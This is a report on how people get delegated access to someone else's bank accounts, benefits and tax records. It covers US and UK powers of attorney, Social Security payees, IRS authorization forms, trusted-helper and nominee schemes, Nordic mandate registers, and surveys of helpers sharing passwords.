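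The small balance can inconvenience an honest helper. If the pot contains £40 and the shopping comes to £55, the card will probably fail at the till, and the neighbour will have to put something back or pay herself. The pot also isn't completely separate from the father's other money. In Starling's example, a customer has £40 in the pot but is £50 overdrawn in the main account. The total balance is minus £10, so the bank may refuse the helper's payment even though the pot isn't empty.

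## How do caregivers and holders of a power of attorney get access to bank accounts?

The helper cards work only while the owner can still manage his own affairs. Santander, for instance, removes a carer once it learns that the owner has lost mental capacity, which may be when he most needs one. A power of attorney, a legal document in which one person authorizes another to act for them in stated matters, can continue after that. It can give the daughter nearly all of her father's powers over his money, but she still has to get his bank to accept it. Banks also offer more limited arrangements, such as read-only access or a phone call to a relative when something looks wrong.

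### Making a power of attorney

Each US state has its own law on powers of attorney. The main model is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2006), which takes effect only in states that enact it. It covers money and property but not medical decisions. The Act calls the delegate an agent, while British law calls her an attorney even if she isn't a lawyer.

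The father makes the document by signing it, or by telling someone else to sign for him in his presence. He doesn't have to sign before a notary, an official who verifies signatures. But under the Act, a notarized signature is presumed genuine, and the rules on when banks must accept a power of attorney cover only notarized ones. A photocopy or scan normally has the same effect as the original.

The daughter's authority begins as soon as her father signs, unless the document sets a later date or event. Some owners want the authority to begin only when they can no longer manage. If the father chooses this and names nobody to decide when he has reached that point, a physician or psychologist has to confirm it in writing, which could delay an urgent payment. In a 2002 survey of lawyers, 61% said their clients preferred immediate powers and 23% said their clients preferred delayed ones. The drafters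 favoured immediate powers, reasoning that anyone the father would trust with his money after he becomes ill should be trustworthy now.

A delegate's authority under a power of attorney survives the account owner's loss of capacity unless the document rules this out. Under an earlier model law, the authority ended at that point unless the document said otherwise, so an owner whose document didn't mention incapacity lost the delegate's help just as he began to need it.

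### What the daughter may do

The father can limit the document to certain matters, such as his bank accounts, or let his daughter do everything he could do himself. Even the broadest general wording leaves out some acts that could use up his property or change who inherits it. Under the Act, the document has to grant these powers expressly:

- making gifts
- creating, changing or ending a trust
- creating or changing survivorship rights, which pass property to a surviving co-owner
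- changing the beneficiary who receives an account or policy when he dies
- passing her authority on to someone else
- giving up his right to a survivor's annuity
- exercising powers that he holds on behalf of other people
- refusing property that would otherwise come to him, in states that include this item.

The rule on delegating authority could matter if the daughter uses an AI agent to pay her father's bills. The Act deals with delegation to "another person", so it doesn't settle whether she would be delegating her authority or just using a tool.

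A delegate who isn't the owner's spouse, ancestor or descendant faces a further restriction. Even if the father appointed the neighbour and allowed her to make gifts, she couldn't give his money to herself or her dependants unless the document said she could. The daughter could include herself in the family's usual Christmas gifts, as long as she kept to her other duties.

A card issuer can decline a forbidden purchase, but a bank can't tell a forbidden gift from any other transfer out of the father's account. The Act also entitles the daughter to expenses and reasonable compensation, so some payments to herself can be legitimate. A $60 transfer to her own account might be a gift or repayment for groceries she bought her father, and the bank doesn't have to find out which.

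### Duties and records

The law mostly relies on the daughter's duties to her father, which he or others can enforce afterwards. Section 114 of the Act imposes three duties that he can't waive. She must do what she knows he reasonably expects, or act in his best interest if she doesn't know. She must also act in good faith and stay within the authority he granted.

Unless the document says otherwise, she must also be loyal to him, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair her judgment, and take the care that delegates in similar circumstances ordinarily take. She must cooperate with whoever makes his medical decisions, and try to preserve his estate plan if she knows it and it still serves his interests. She can benefit from a decision herself if she made it carefully and for his good. Older law required a delegate to act solely for the owner's benefit, which was hard to apply to relatives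 who share property with the owner or expect to inherit it.

The daughter must keep a record of the money she receives and spends for her father. Unlike Exchange's audit log, the delegate writes this record herself. She normally has to show it only if a court orders her to, or if her father, his guardian or an agency that protects vulnerable adults asks. She then has 30 days to produce it or explain why she needs longer.

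Her brother isn't on that list, because the drafters wanted to protect the father's financial privacy. The brother could still ask a court to review her conduct, as could a caregiver or the bank. The father can have the case dismissed unless the court finds that he no longer has the capacity to revoke her authority. If she has broken the rules, she has to restore what her father lost and repay any legal costs she paid with his money.

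### Ending a power of attorney

The power of attorney ends when the father dies or revokes it, which he can do at any time while he has capacity. It also ends on any end date set in the document or when its purpose is complete. If the daughter dies, resigns or loses capacity, it ends unless he has named a successor. If he had appointed his wife, her authority would normally end when either of them filed for divorce.

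A power of attorney doesn't end just because it is old, and a newer one doesn't cancel it unless the newer document expressly says so. If a father appointed a neighbour in 2019 and his daughter in 2026, both could have authority over the same account.

Unlike cancelling a bank login, revoking a power of attorney doesn't affect anyone who acts in good faith without actually knowing about it, under section 110 of the Act. Suppose the father tells the neighbour that her authority is over but doesn't tell the bank. If she then withdraws $2,000, the bank can treat the withdrawal as valid. Telling the bank may not be enough either, because the test under the Act is whether the employee handling the transaction knows. If he tells a clerk at his local branch but a colleague across town never hears about it, the bank could still be protected when that colleague pays her.

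### When a bank accepts or refuses

Section 119 protects a bank that accepts a notarized power of attorney in good faith, even if someone forged the signature, the delegate's authority has ended or the delegate is exceeding it, as long as the bank doesn't actually know about the problem. The bank may ask the delegate to certify facts under penalty of perjury, and may request a translation or a lawyer's opinion. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws put the risk of an invalid document on the account owner because its drafters thought banks would otherwise refuse too many powers of attorney, leaving families to ask a court for a guardian.

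Section 120 gives the bank seven business days to accept the document or ask for one of those extra items, and five more after it receives the item. The bank can therefore take 12 business days, plus any time the daughter may need in between to find a lawyer. The bank can't demand that she use its own form.

A bank can refuse a power of attorney if it believes in good faith that the document is invalid or doesn't cover the request. It can also refuse if it reports a suspicion that the delegate is abusing the account owner, or knows that someone else has. If it refuses without a valid reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the legal fees, but this is of limited use when a care home bill is due within days. States can also choose a narrower version of section 120 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act that covers only standard forms, including military ones.

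Whitton (2007), the drafting committee's reporter, wrote that a power of attorney is only as effective as others' willingness to accept it. In her 2002 survey of professionals, 63% of respondents had occasional difficulty getting one accepted and 17% had frequent difficulty. The survey predates the Act and doesn't show what share of documents banks refused.

More recent US evidence consists largely of individual cases. *Why Did Financial Institutions Refuse to Honor Her Power of Attorney?*, published by AARP, the US organization for people over 50, describes Kristen McDermott's attempts to access the accounts of her mother, who had dementia. According to FindLaw, the investment company Vanguard wanted its own form, and USAA, which serves military families, wouldn't deal with McDermott because she wasn't a member. In another case published by AARP, a bank clerk told a daughter with valid forms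 that she needed a court order.

Banks also reject documents because they are very old or because the bank wants the owner to appear in person, according to AARP. Where the broader version of section 120 applies, a bank has no good reason to refuse a valid notarized document because it is old or isn't on the bank's own form. In *My family member signed a power of attorney (POA)*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, advises families to ask for the branch manager or the bank's lawyer. That may help when a clerk has misunderstood the rules. FindLaw suggests this is common enough that the answer depends on the employee.

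### Checking a power of attorney online in the UK

England and Wales have an official record of lasting powers of attorney that a bank can consult. An account owner can make a lasting power of attorney, which continues if he loses mental capacity. The form needs witnesses and a certificate provider, who confirms that the owner understands it and that nobody is pressuring him. According to the government's *Make and register your lasting power of attorney*, the attorney can't use it until the owner or attorney has registered it with the Office of the Public Guardian.

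The agency launched an online service in July 2020 after working on it with HSBC and the government's benefits department, as described in the Office of the Public Guardian's *We've launched the new Use a lasting power of attorney service* (2020). It works in four steps:

1. The agency sends the owner and attorney an activation key, which either can use to add the document to an online account.
2. One of them creates a 13-character access code and gives it to the bank.
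3. The bank enters the code and the owner's surname, according to *Using the View an LPA service*.
4. The bank sees a one-page summary of whether the document is still valid, who the attorneys are, how they must make decisions and what restrictions apply. *View a lasting power of attorney* lists these details.

The owner can also see who has viewed the document, according to *Getting started with Use an LPA*. Use an LPA is a simple mandate register, a shared official record of who may act for whom that many services can consult. Unlike a photocopy, it shows whether the authority still exists. But a bank that stores the summary and never checks again could miss a later revocation. The service also leaves out documents registered before 2016, those from Scotland and Northern Ireland, and the older type called an enduring power of attorney.

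Few attorneys had benefited from the online service by the end of 2023. The British consumer organization Which? surveyed 1,530 people who had used a power of attorney in the previous three years for *Almost 3 in 10 struggle to use power of attorney at banks*. More than half had never heard of the service, and only one in six of those who knew of it had used it successfully, which is fewer than one in twelve of everyone surveyed. Most of the banks accepted the code, but attorneys usually had to write it on a form and post the form or take it to a branch.

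Almost three in ten attorneys in the Which? survey had difficulty with a bank or building society. Registration took up to 15 days after a bank received the papers. Nine of the 21 firms that Which? contacted allowed attorneys to register online. Of the attorneys who used Coventry Building Society, 70% found registration easy, compared with 43% at the Co-operative Bank. In the worst case Which? describes, a son fought Post Office Money for two years over his father's savings and spent more than half of the money on legal fees.

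### Getting a separate login

A bank that accepts a power of attorney may not let the attorney bank online. Which? found that almost all the banks offered attorneys online access, but often with conditions. Nationwide offered it only to attorneys who were already its customers. HSBC offered it only if the account owner didn't have online access, so an owner who banked online would have had to give that up. The US Act's rules on accepting a power of attorney don't mention online access.

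According to HSBC's *What the attorney can do*, the bank issues an attorney a debit card in her own name but a cheque book in the customer's. Cater Allen, another UK bank, says in *Power of attorney* that it removes the customer's access if the power of attorney can only be registered after he has lost capacity. This protects him from mistakes but also prevents him from monitoring the attorney.

An account owner who appoints two attorneys has to decide whether each may act alone. Requiring them to act together protects the owner, because either can stop the other from taking money. But seven of the banking brands Which? contacted, including HSBC, Lloyds and NatWest, denied online banking to attorneys who had to act together, evidently because their systems had no way to require two approvals for one payment.

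Arrangements for two attorneys can go wrong even when they include online access. Anne Bell and her sister both acted for their mother at the Co-operative Bank. The bank let Anne use online banking but not the post, and let her sister use the post but not online banking. When it flagged a care home payment as possible fraud, it asked Anne to phone, then refused to speak to her because only her sister had a telephone password.

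### Lighter arrangements

A UK bank customer can sign a third-party mandate, which authorises the bank to take instructions from a named helper. A mandate suits a hospital stay or a long trip, but it normally ends if the customer loses mental capacity. To prepare for that, the customer would need to set up a power of attorney.

In the US, families often use a joint account so that a helper can pay bills. The CFPB's *Advisory for financial institutions on preventing and responding to elder financial exploitation* (2016) warns that the helper could withdraw the money for herself, that her creditors might claim it, and that the account could interfere with the owner's plans for his estate. It recommends that banks routinely offer a convenience account instead, which lets the helper pay the owner's bills while the money remains his. This reduces the risks to his estate and from her creditors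 more than the risk of theft, since she can still make withdrawals.

Read-only access avoids that problem, and it would have let the daughter spot the $1,800 roofing payment from her own home. Bank of American Fork in Utah pioneered the idea, according to *Banking and financial services for a dementia-friendly America*, a guide from NCRC, a US coalition that campaigns for fair access to banking. Read-only access can also protect caregivers from unfair suspicion, according to the guide.

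A trusted contact has even less access. Bank staff can call her if they suspect fraud, a health crisis or another emergency, according to Generations, the journal of the American Society on Aging. She can't see the account or make transactions or decisions unless she has some other legal authority, according to CFPB guidance (2021). If the daughter were her father's trusted contact, the bank could phone her about the roofing payment, but she couldn't cancel it.

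The CFPB's nonbinding 2016 advisory recommended read-only access, withdrawal limits, alerts and advance consent to contact a trusted person. It also urged banks to decide promptly whether to accept powers of attorney. ABA Banking Journal (2022), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, reports that the bureau suggested read-only access, convenience accounts and trusted contacts again in October 2022.

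No one seems to have published a count of how many US institutions offer read-only access. The nearest figure comes from a 2019 survey by the American Bankers Association's foundation. The ABA Banking Journal reported that about half of the banks surveyed had procedures for customers to consent to sharing account information with a named financial caregiver. This sharing could be limited to a phone call about suspected fraud, so the share of banks offering a continuous view of the account may be much lower.

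### How much abuse is there?

The available figures don't show how often relatives or holders of a power of attorney steal. In 2016 the CFPB reported that one in five older Americans said they had been victims of financial exploitation, which it defined as the illegal or improper use of a person's funds, property or assets. That definition includes a stranger's phone scam as well as a daughter's misuse of a power of attorney.

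The ABA Banking Journal describes a CFPB study of 180,000 reports of suspected exploitation that banks filed with the US government. Adults over 70 lost an average of $41,800, and 7% of them lost more than $100,000. These are suspicions rather than court findings, and banks may be more likely to notice large losses. Kali, writing for the NCRC, gives a total of $6 billion for 2013 to 2017, but this includes failed attempts. She also cites research that found only one in 44 cases of elder financial abuse was reported. Multiplying the $6 billion by 44 would not give a reliable total, because unreported cases may involve much smaller sums.

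The totals above don't show how many people hold a power of attorney or how many of them abuse it, so the father can't use them to estimate the risk of appointing his daughter.

### Do the safeguards work?

The evidence that banks use safeguards is stronger than the evidence that those safeguards prevent theft. ABA Banking Journal's *New Survey Highlights Banks' Efforts to Protect Older Americans* (2017) reported that 71% of banks gave frontline staff extra training to spot abuse and 64% used automated tools to monitor older customers' accounts. The survey didn't compare losses at banks with and without these measures. The CFPB's advisory says only that features such as read-only access "could reduce the risk".

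The CFPB later acknowledged gaps in its knowledge of whether older people know about and understand the features that banks promote to them. In early 2024 it questioned 2,721 adults for its *National Age-Friendly Banking Survey* (2026). The questions covered people's experiences with their banks, so the answers can show whether people want or use a feature but not whether it stops theft.

Read-only access has the strongest case because even a dishonest helper can't use it to take money. It can still expose private information, and it helps catch theft by others only if the helper checks the account. The rule that a power of attorney must expressly authorize gifts and beneficiary changes offers weaker protection at the bank, which may not recognize a forbidden transfer, but it gives the family a clear basis for getting the money back.

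How well a trusted contact protects the owner depends heavily on whom the owner chooses. In the 2017 survey, 77% of banks said they called the financial caregiver when they suspected fraud. Calling the caregiver works well when the suspect is a stranger, but it could warn a caregiver who was stealing. If the father gives his daughter a power of attorney, he could name the neighbour as his trusted contact, so that the bank has someone else to call.

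## How do government services let one person act for another?

A power of attorney that satisfies a bank may not satisfy a government agency. Suppose a father signs one that gives his daughter authority over all his money. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) still won't accept it as authority to manage his retirement benefit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, will deal with her, but only about the taxes and years he lists on a form. In Finland and Norway, many agencies check one shared record of who may act for whom.

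### Social Security chooses the delegate

When someone can't manage their Social Security benefits, the Social Security Administration appoints a representative payee, a person or organization that receives the money and spends it on the beneficiary's needs. US law generally lets nobody else control the payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025). A daughter who already holds her father's power of attorney would therefore still have to become his payee to manage his benefits.

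The US Treasury, which issues the payments, also rejects general powers of attorney for recurring benefit checks. It accepts only a special one, which describes the payments and states that the owner isn't transferring his right to them. In 2004 it explained that a delegate can more easily abuse a general power, and that the special wording makes clear to everyone who handles the check that the owner still has the right to the money.

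A power of attorney also differs from a payee's appointment in who chooses the representative. The father picks his attorney while he has capacity. The SSA presumes that an adult can manage his own benefits, and appoints a payee only if it concludes from legal, medical or other evidence that he can't. It then decides who would serve him best. The daughter would have to apply and, where practicable, attend an in-person interview. The agency would verify her identity, look into any serious convictions, and check whether it had ever removed her as a payee for misusing funds. Her power of attorney would count in her favour, as a sign that her father trusts her.

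As payee, she would control only his Social Security benefits. According to the Social Security Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Representative Payees*, she couldn't manage his private pension or sign legal documents for him, apart from Social Security's own. She would have to keep the money in an account whose title shows that it belongs to him, and she couldn't charge for her work. Once she had met his needs, he would have a right to some spending money, even if she disapproved of what he bought.

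The SSA relies on the payee's own records instead of approving each purchase. Power-of-attorney law does the same, but the SSA asks for records more often. Many payees have to file a report every year, and the agency or a partner organization may review a payee in more depth. A 2018 law exempted beneficiaries' spouses from the annual report, but the exemption doesn't cover a daughter looking after her father. A payee who misuses benefits has to repay them, and may face a fine and prison if convicted.

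The Congressional Research Service reports that about 5.7 million payees managed $81.4 billion for 7.7 million people in the 2024 financial year. Nearly every child who receives benefits has a payee, but only 1% of retired workers had one in December 2024. A 2016 study found that about 9% of retirees aged 70 or over with dementia had a payee, while roughly 63% of retirees that age with dementia or milder impairment had granted a power of attorney for health decisions. Health powers of attorney don't cover money, so they aren't a direct alternative to a payee, but the figures suggest that families plan for incapacity far more often than they use the SSA's payee process.

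### Nobody else may use the father's login

The Social Security Administration (SSA) forbids anyone else to use a person's online account, "even with your written or verbal permission", according to its *Create an Account*. It treats unauthorized use as misrepresenting one's identity to the federal government, which can lead to criminal or civil penalties. The father's consent therefore makes no difference here, though it might at his bank. The SSA's *Terms of Service* add that it may monitor, record and audit what people do in its online services.

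A payee signs in to her own account rather than the beneficiary's, then switches to a separate portal where she can see his benefit details, report wages and complete the annual accounting, according to a Social Security Administration leaflet (2019). The agency can therefore tell the payee from the beneficiary.

Families have difficulty when they want a more limited arrangement. The father forgets bills but can still run his own affairs, so he shouldn't need a payee, and he isn't allowed to share his login with his daughter. She could fill in a benefit application for him, but he would have to sign it himself. If he weren't with her, the SSA would mail it to him to check and sign.

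A letter to the Arizona Daily Star describes what can go wrong. The writer asked a Social Security clerk for permission to make enquiries on their father's behalf, and the clerk made the writer his representative payee. To undo this, the family had to bring a doctor's note saying the father could manage his own affairs. Another clerk then made the father his own payee, which seemed to leave him with the reporting duties. This is only one family's account, but the first clerk apparently responded to a request for something like read-only access by giving the writer control of the father's income.

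### The IRS limits each grant by tax, form and year

The father can use IRS Form 2848 to let someone represent him, or Form 8821 to let someone see his tax records. On either form he has to list the type of tax, the tax form and the years, for example "Income, 1040, 2025". If he writes "All years" or "All taxes", the IRS sends the form back, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 2848* (2021). He can include future years, but only up to three years after the end of the year in which the IRS receives the form, so a form received in December 2026 can't cover years after 2029.

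Form 2848 also restricts whom he can choose. A representative has to be an individual who is either a close relative or has the right to practise before the IRS, such as a lawyer or accountant. The daughter qualifies because she is his child, but the neighbour qualifies only if she belongs to one of the listed professions.

For the years on the form, the daughter could do nearly everything her father could, including negotiating and signing agreements. The exceptions are strict ones:

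- She could never cash his refund check or have the refund paid into an account she controls.
- She couldn't bring in another representative without his express permission.
- She could sign his income tax return only if he were ill or injured, if he had been out of the country for at least 60 days before the deadline, or if the IRS agreed to some other good reason. He would also have to grant that power on the form.
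- She couldn't fetch his records through an outside company's software unless he ticked a box for it.

The last rule concerns companies that sell programs for retrieving, storing and displaying IRS records. The father can trust his daughter with the records without trusting the program she uses, and the form requires him to decide about each.

Form 8821 grants read-only access. The designee can be any person, company or organization, so the neighbour is eligible. The father could limit the access to a single item, such as the balance he owes. The neighbour couldn't speak for him, receive his refund or name a substitute, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8821* (2021). If she used the information for another purpose or passed it on without his permission, he could sue her for penalties.

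The IRS also offers two lighter arrangements, which the IRS (2026) compared with the forms in August:

| Authorization | What the other person can do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney (Form 2848) | Represent the taxpayer and see records | When either side ends it |
| Tax information authorization (Form 8821) | See records | When either side ends it |
| Third-party designee, named on the tax return | Discuss that return with the IRS | Generally one year after the return was due |
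| Oral disclosure | Hear tax information during a call or meeting | When the conversation ends, unless stated otherwise |

The two forms are precise about which tax years they cover but not about how long the access lasts. The daughter could still have authority over her father's 2025 return in 2032, even if he had forgotten signing the form.

### Recording and withdrawing an IRS grant

The IRS records most of these grants in its Centralized Authorization File, a database that lets staff see who may act for a taxpayer without asking for the document. The database leaves out some one-off matters, such as an application for an employer's tax number, so for those the representative has to send the form to the office handling the matter. A new Form 2848 in the database generally cancels an earlier one for the same matter unless the taxpayer asks to keep both, which is the opposite of the usual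 rule under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act.

Tax professionals can request a power of attorney online by entering the taxpayer's details, selecting the taxes and years, and signing electronically. The taxpayer then has 120 days to approve the request in their own IRS account, according to the IRS's *Manage authorizations in real-time with Tax Pro Account*. The IRS adds most approved requests to its database immediately.

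The daughter can request viewing access this way but not a power of attorney. According to the IRS's *Tax Pro Account* page, only lawyers, accountants and similar professionals can request a power of attorney online. As a relative, she would have to upload, mail or fax Form 2848 and wait for the IRS to process it.

The IRS recently took about 10 business days on average to process an authorization, with waits ranging from one day to more than 26, according to *The IRS CAF processing crisis*, an opinion article in the trade publication Accounting Today. The article says that people filed nearly 7 million authorizations in 2025, partly because large tax companies submit Form 8821 in bulk. In August 2026 the IRS removed a five-business-day processing time from its staff instructions, citing continuing delays (*5 Business Day Processing Timeframe for Form 2848/8821 Removed*, 2026).

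The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS, wants secure ways for taxpayers to approve a request without an online account. *MSP #7* suggests options such as time-limited approval codes and identity checks by video. The IRS refused, arguing that requiring both parties to sign in protects taxpayers from fraudulent requests. Both have a point, because a thief who could approve his own request would get years of financial records, but an 81-year-old who can't manage the online account is among the people most likely to need a representative.

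A representative can end an IRS authorization faster than the taxpayer who granted it. If she has linked her IRS number to her online account, she can withdraw there with immediate effect. Under the IRS instructions, the taxpayer writes "REVOKE" across the first page of his copy, signs and dates it, and posts or faxes it. If he has lost his copy, he has to send a statement listing the taxes, the years and the person whose authority he is ending. It may be quicker for him to approve a different professional online for the same taxes and years, because that cancels the earlier authorization.

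The IRS itself can also cut off a representative. If it suspects that someone has compromised a representative's number, it can suspend that number while it investigates. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the representative then can't represent any client, including those whose records nobody has touched.

### A 90-day helper and three separate roles

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has a simpler service for families. The daughter registers online as a "trusted helper" and her father accepts within 28 days. If he can't go online, she may be able to phone HMRC for him, provided he is in the room with her. Her access ends after 90 days unless they set it up again, according to the government guide *Help friends or family with their tax*. She can help up to five people, and each remains legally responsible for their own tax.

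She could check her father's income tax, update his personal tax account and look at his state pension and National Insurance record. She couldn't use the service for Self Assessment, the yearly tax return some people have to file, according to *Appoint someone to deal with HMRC on your behalf*. HMRC sets these limits, so her father can't let her see his pension record but not his tax.

A grant that expires automatically would suit the neighbour, who is helping only until Easter, but it means the daughter has to register again every three months. HMRC's *Research into the trusted helper population* similarly found that close relatives tended to help with many parts of a person's life, while friends and neighbours dealt with occasional tax questions. Users were generally very positive about the service, although people who never managed to set it up could not have reported on using it.

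Australia separates the helper's powers instead. Centrelink, which handles the country's social security payments, offers three main roles:

- **Person permitted to enquire.** This person can ask questions about the owner's payments and services, according to Services Australia's *Someone to act on your behalf* (2026).
- **Correspondence nominee.** This delegate can claim and manage payments, sign forms, attend appointments and receive copies of letters.
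- **Payment nominee.** This delegate receives the money, has to spend it for the owner's benefit and must keep records.

One person can be both kinds of nominee, or the owner can appoint two people, according to myGov's *Become a Centrelink nominee*. The daughter could deal with the letters while the neighbour received the money and did the shopping, so that neither could both change a claim and spend the money. The person who wrote to the Arizona newspaper seems to have wanted the role of dealing with letters, which the Australian system offers without requiring a finding that the father is incapable.

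A nominee signs in to myGov, the Australian government's online portal, as herself. According to Services Australia's staff guidance, she then chooses whether to deal with her own affairs or those of someone she represents. She can't link her login to the other person's records as if they were her own. A daughter who is her father's nominee can't see his wife's information on that basis alone.

The arrangement lasts until either side cancels it. Jongen, the agency's general manager, writes in his column *Authorising a helping hand with Centrelink payments* that the owner can still deal with Centrelink directly and can cancel by phone or online at any time. He also advises anyone with a power of attorney to have the same person appointed as nominee, so Australian families may need two separate authorisations as well.

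### One record for many services

If the father lived in Finland, he could record his daughter's authority once and have several services rely on it. Suomi.fi e-Authorizations is a national mandate register, run by the Digital and Population Data Services Agency. It works as follows:

1. The father signs in with a strong form of electronic identification, such as his online banking credentials, and identifies his daughter.
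2. He chooses one or more mandate themes. A theme is a type of business, such as dealing with a pharmacy or handling taxes.
3. He sets the period for which the mandate is valid and confirms it.
4. The daughter signs in to a participating service as herself and chooses to act for her father. The service asks the register whether she has a current mandate for that type of business, and refuses her if she doesn't.
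5. The father can look up the mandates he has given and cancel any of them.

The daughter can also start the process by sending him a request. For a company, the register uses official business records to establish who may grant mandates on the company's behalf. The managing director could then authorize a bookkeeper to handle only the company's taxes.

Norway's Altinn, a portal run by the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, does a similar job mainly for businesses. Companies use it to send tax returns, annual accounts and other reports to the government. Altinn takes each organization's official roles, such as managing director or board chair, from the national business register. People in those roles can pass rights to an employee or another firm, for one service or a package of related ones. When the employee signs in and selects the company, Altinn checks whether she has the right to use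 the service she has opened.

These registers record permissions. The list of mandates shows the father that his daughter is allowed to handle his taxes, but it doesn't show which returns she has opened. To see that, he would need an audit log from the tax office.

### How the two approaches compare

A shared register saves the owner the most effort when a helper deals with several agencies. An American family may have to deal separately with the SSA, the IRS and a bank, each with its own form and its own rules about who can be a delegate. The effort saved depends on how many services are connected to the register. A shared register also increases the harm from fraud, because someone who tricks the owner into approving one broad mandate could use it at every connected service it covers.

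The single-agency forms can be more precise than categories shared by several organizations, which have to be broader to mean the same thing in all of them. The IRS, for example, can define access in its own terms, such as the tax year, and can limit a designee to the balance due on one return. Altinn partly avoids the need for broad categories by letting a company delegate a single service, although each extra choice gives the person granting access more to understand.

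The clearest advantage of registers is in ending access. A service checks the register when the daughter tries to act, so a cancellation can stop her next attempt without the father writing to each agency. It may not end a session she has already opened, or reach a service that relies on a stored copy of the register. A single agency can also offer online cancellation, as the Australian nominee service does, so the slow paper route at the IRS results from how the IRS set up its system.

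### When the delegate is software

Altinn also lets an organization delegate rights to a program, which it calls a system user. This is ordinary software, not necessarily an AI agent. A typical example would be a payroll program that follows fixed rules to report wages to the tax office each month.

The software's supplier registers the program in Altinn and lists the rights it needs. Someone with the authority to delegate those rights then approves the request on the customer's behalf, which creates a system user belonging to the customer. Before the program sends a report, it obtains a short-lived access token from Maskinporten, the Norwegian government's login service for machines. The token identifies the system user and the organization it acts for. The receiving service can then check with Altinn that the system user has the right it is trying to use.

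An older version of Altinn gave a company's software a username and password. The newer version uses a "system user", which ties the program to a named customer and a list of rights. The customer can delete the system user without changing anyone's password. An accounting firm can also connect its clients to a system user, so one program can file for each of them.

The person who approves the request can pass on only the rights they have the power to delegate, and the program can use only the services that accept system users. If the payroll program sends the wrong figures, the employer still has to correct them and answer to the tax office, as it would if a clerk had typed them in.

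A company could in principle have an AI agent act through a system user. Altinn would enforce the same list of rights, so an agent with permission to report wages couldn't change the company's registered address. But the tax office would learn only which system sent the report and for whom, not whether a fixed rule or an AI model determined its contents.

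## Why do people share passwords when delegation is available?

Many banks, hospitals and government agencies let an owner name a delegate, but helpers often log in with the owner's password anyway. Some already hold a power of attorney, and others are parents whose child's hospital would give them their own login. Most of the research covers banking and medical records. The hospital measurements are better because researchers can compare how many helpers register for a separate login with how many write messages from the patient's account.

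### How many helpers know the password?

In *Unofficial Proxies*, Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers (2022) surveyed 42 people in Canada who help an older adult with banking. Many helped online, especially those who were older adults themselves, and the online helpers often knew the other person's login details. In *The Prevalence and Predictors of Digital Proxy Behavior in the United States*, Foong, Zakaria and colleagues (2025) report that, in that survey, 28% had formal access and 59% knew the login. In *Beyond the 'Unofficial Proxy'*, Barber, Soubutts and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in the UK and found the same practice.

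Between December 2022 and February 2023, Foong and colleagues surveyed 657 US adults, matched to the national population. Almost half, 320 people, had at some time helped another adult with online financial or medical accounts. The researchers classed helpers as formal if they had a joint account, a caregiver account or a separate login, and as informal otherwise. About a third of the financial helpers and about a third of the medical helpers were informal. The two informal groups only partly overlapped, so 146 of the 320 had helped informally in at least one area.

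Informal helpers don't always log in as the account owner. A father might type his own password while a neighbour sits beside him and tells him where to click. About half of the informal helpers, or roughly 10% of all adults in the survey, knew the owner's username and password. The real figure could be higher, because the survey counted a daughter with a joint account as a formal helper even if she usually used her father's login.

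The most recent figures come from Devon Fields Consulting's *Hidden Heroes* (2026), a British report funded by the cash machine network LINK. YouGov surveyed 849 adults who had helped someone with banking or money in the previous year, though the sample isn't nationally representative. Of these helpers, 54% had no formal authority. The most common way of helping was to sit with the account owner while they logged in, but 26% said the owner shared passwords or security codes with them, and 17% used their own device to log in for the owner.

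People still shared passwords with helpers who had formal authority. Of the 456 helpers without any, 19% had received passwords or codes. The share works out to about a third among the other helpers, most of whom had some formal authority. Devon Fields Consulting also found that people with a lasting power of attorney were more likely to use the owner's security details.

### Few patients register a helper

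A patient portal is a website or app where patients can read test results, book appointments and write to their doctors. Many portals let a patient register a helper, who gets a separate username and password. According to *Shared Access to Patient Portals for Older Adults*, this gives the patient more control over granting and withdrawing access, and lets staff see who is writing to them. If a daughter instead uses her father's login to write that his new tablets are working well, his doctor will take it as the father's own opinion.

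*Patient Portals to Support Care Partner Engagement in Adolescent and Adult Populations* (Gleason, Peereboom and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies. Six of them counted registered helpers on adults' accounts, and all six found that fewer than 3% of accounts had one. That alone is weak evidence, because most adults may not need a helper. But in two other studies, one of people with diabetes and one of people aged 85 or over, researchers read messages sent from patients' own logins to work out who had written them. Helpers had written between 20% and 60% of those messages.

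Registration was higher in *A Multisite Demonstration of Shared Access to Older Adults' Patient Portals* (Gleason, DesRoches and colleagues, 2025), which covered 16,005 patients aged 65 or over at five US clinics. About 10% had a registered helper, ranging from 5% in primary care to 25% at a geriatric clinic. Of the 91 helpers who answered a survey, 48 said they logged in as the patient, 31 used their own login and 12 did both. Only 15% of the patients and helpers invited to the survey responded, so these proportions are rough.

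### Detecting parents in teenagers' accounts

Every US state lets minors consent to some kinds of care, which can include contraception or treatment for drug use. Hospitals therefore give teenagers their own portal accounts and offer parents a separate login that shows less. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* (Ip, Yang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often parents and other guardians used the teenager's account instead.

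They wrote a program to search 25,642 messages that patients' accounts at three children's hospitals had sent between June 2014 and February 2020. It flagged an account if at least one message did any of the following:

- referred to the patient in the third person, as in "Maya needs her inhaler before Friday"
- contained a phrase such as "my son" or "my daughter"
- ended with the name of a guardian whom the hospital had on file.

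To measure the program's errors, two doctors at each hospital read the messages from a sample of 200 accounts without knowing what the program had flagged. The researchers treated the doctors' joint verdict as correct.

| | Nationwide Children's | Rady Children's | Stanford Children's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that had sent a message | 949 of 1,313 | 1,780 of 5,452 | 700 of 2,312 |
| Those with a separate login for a guardian | 7% | 0.3% | 10% |
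| Those the program flagged | 57% | 53% | 52% |
| Guardian-used accounts it caught (sensitivity) | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Other accounts it correctly left unflagged (specificity) | 91% | 97% | 95% |
| Corrected estimate of guardian use (95% confidence interval) | 76% (73–88%) | 64% (59–69%) | 70% (62–74%) |

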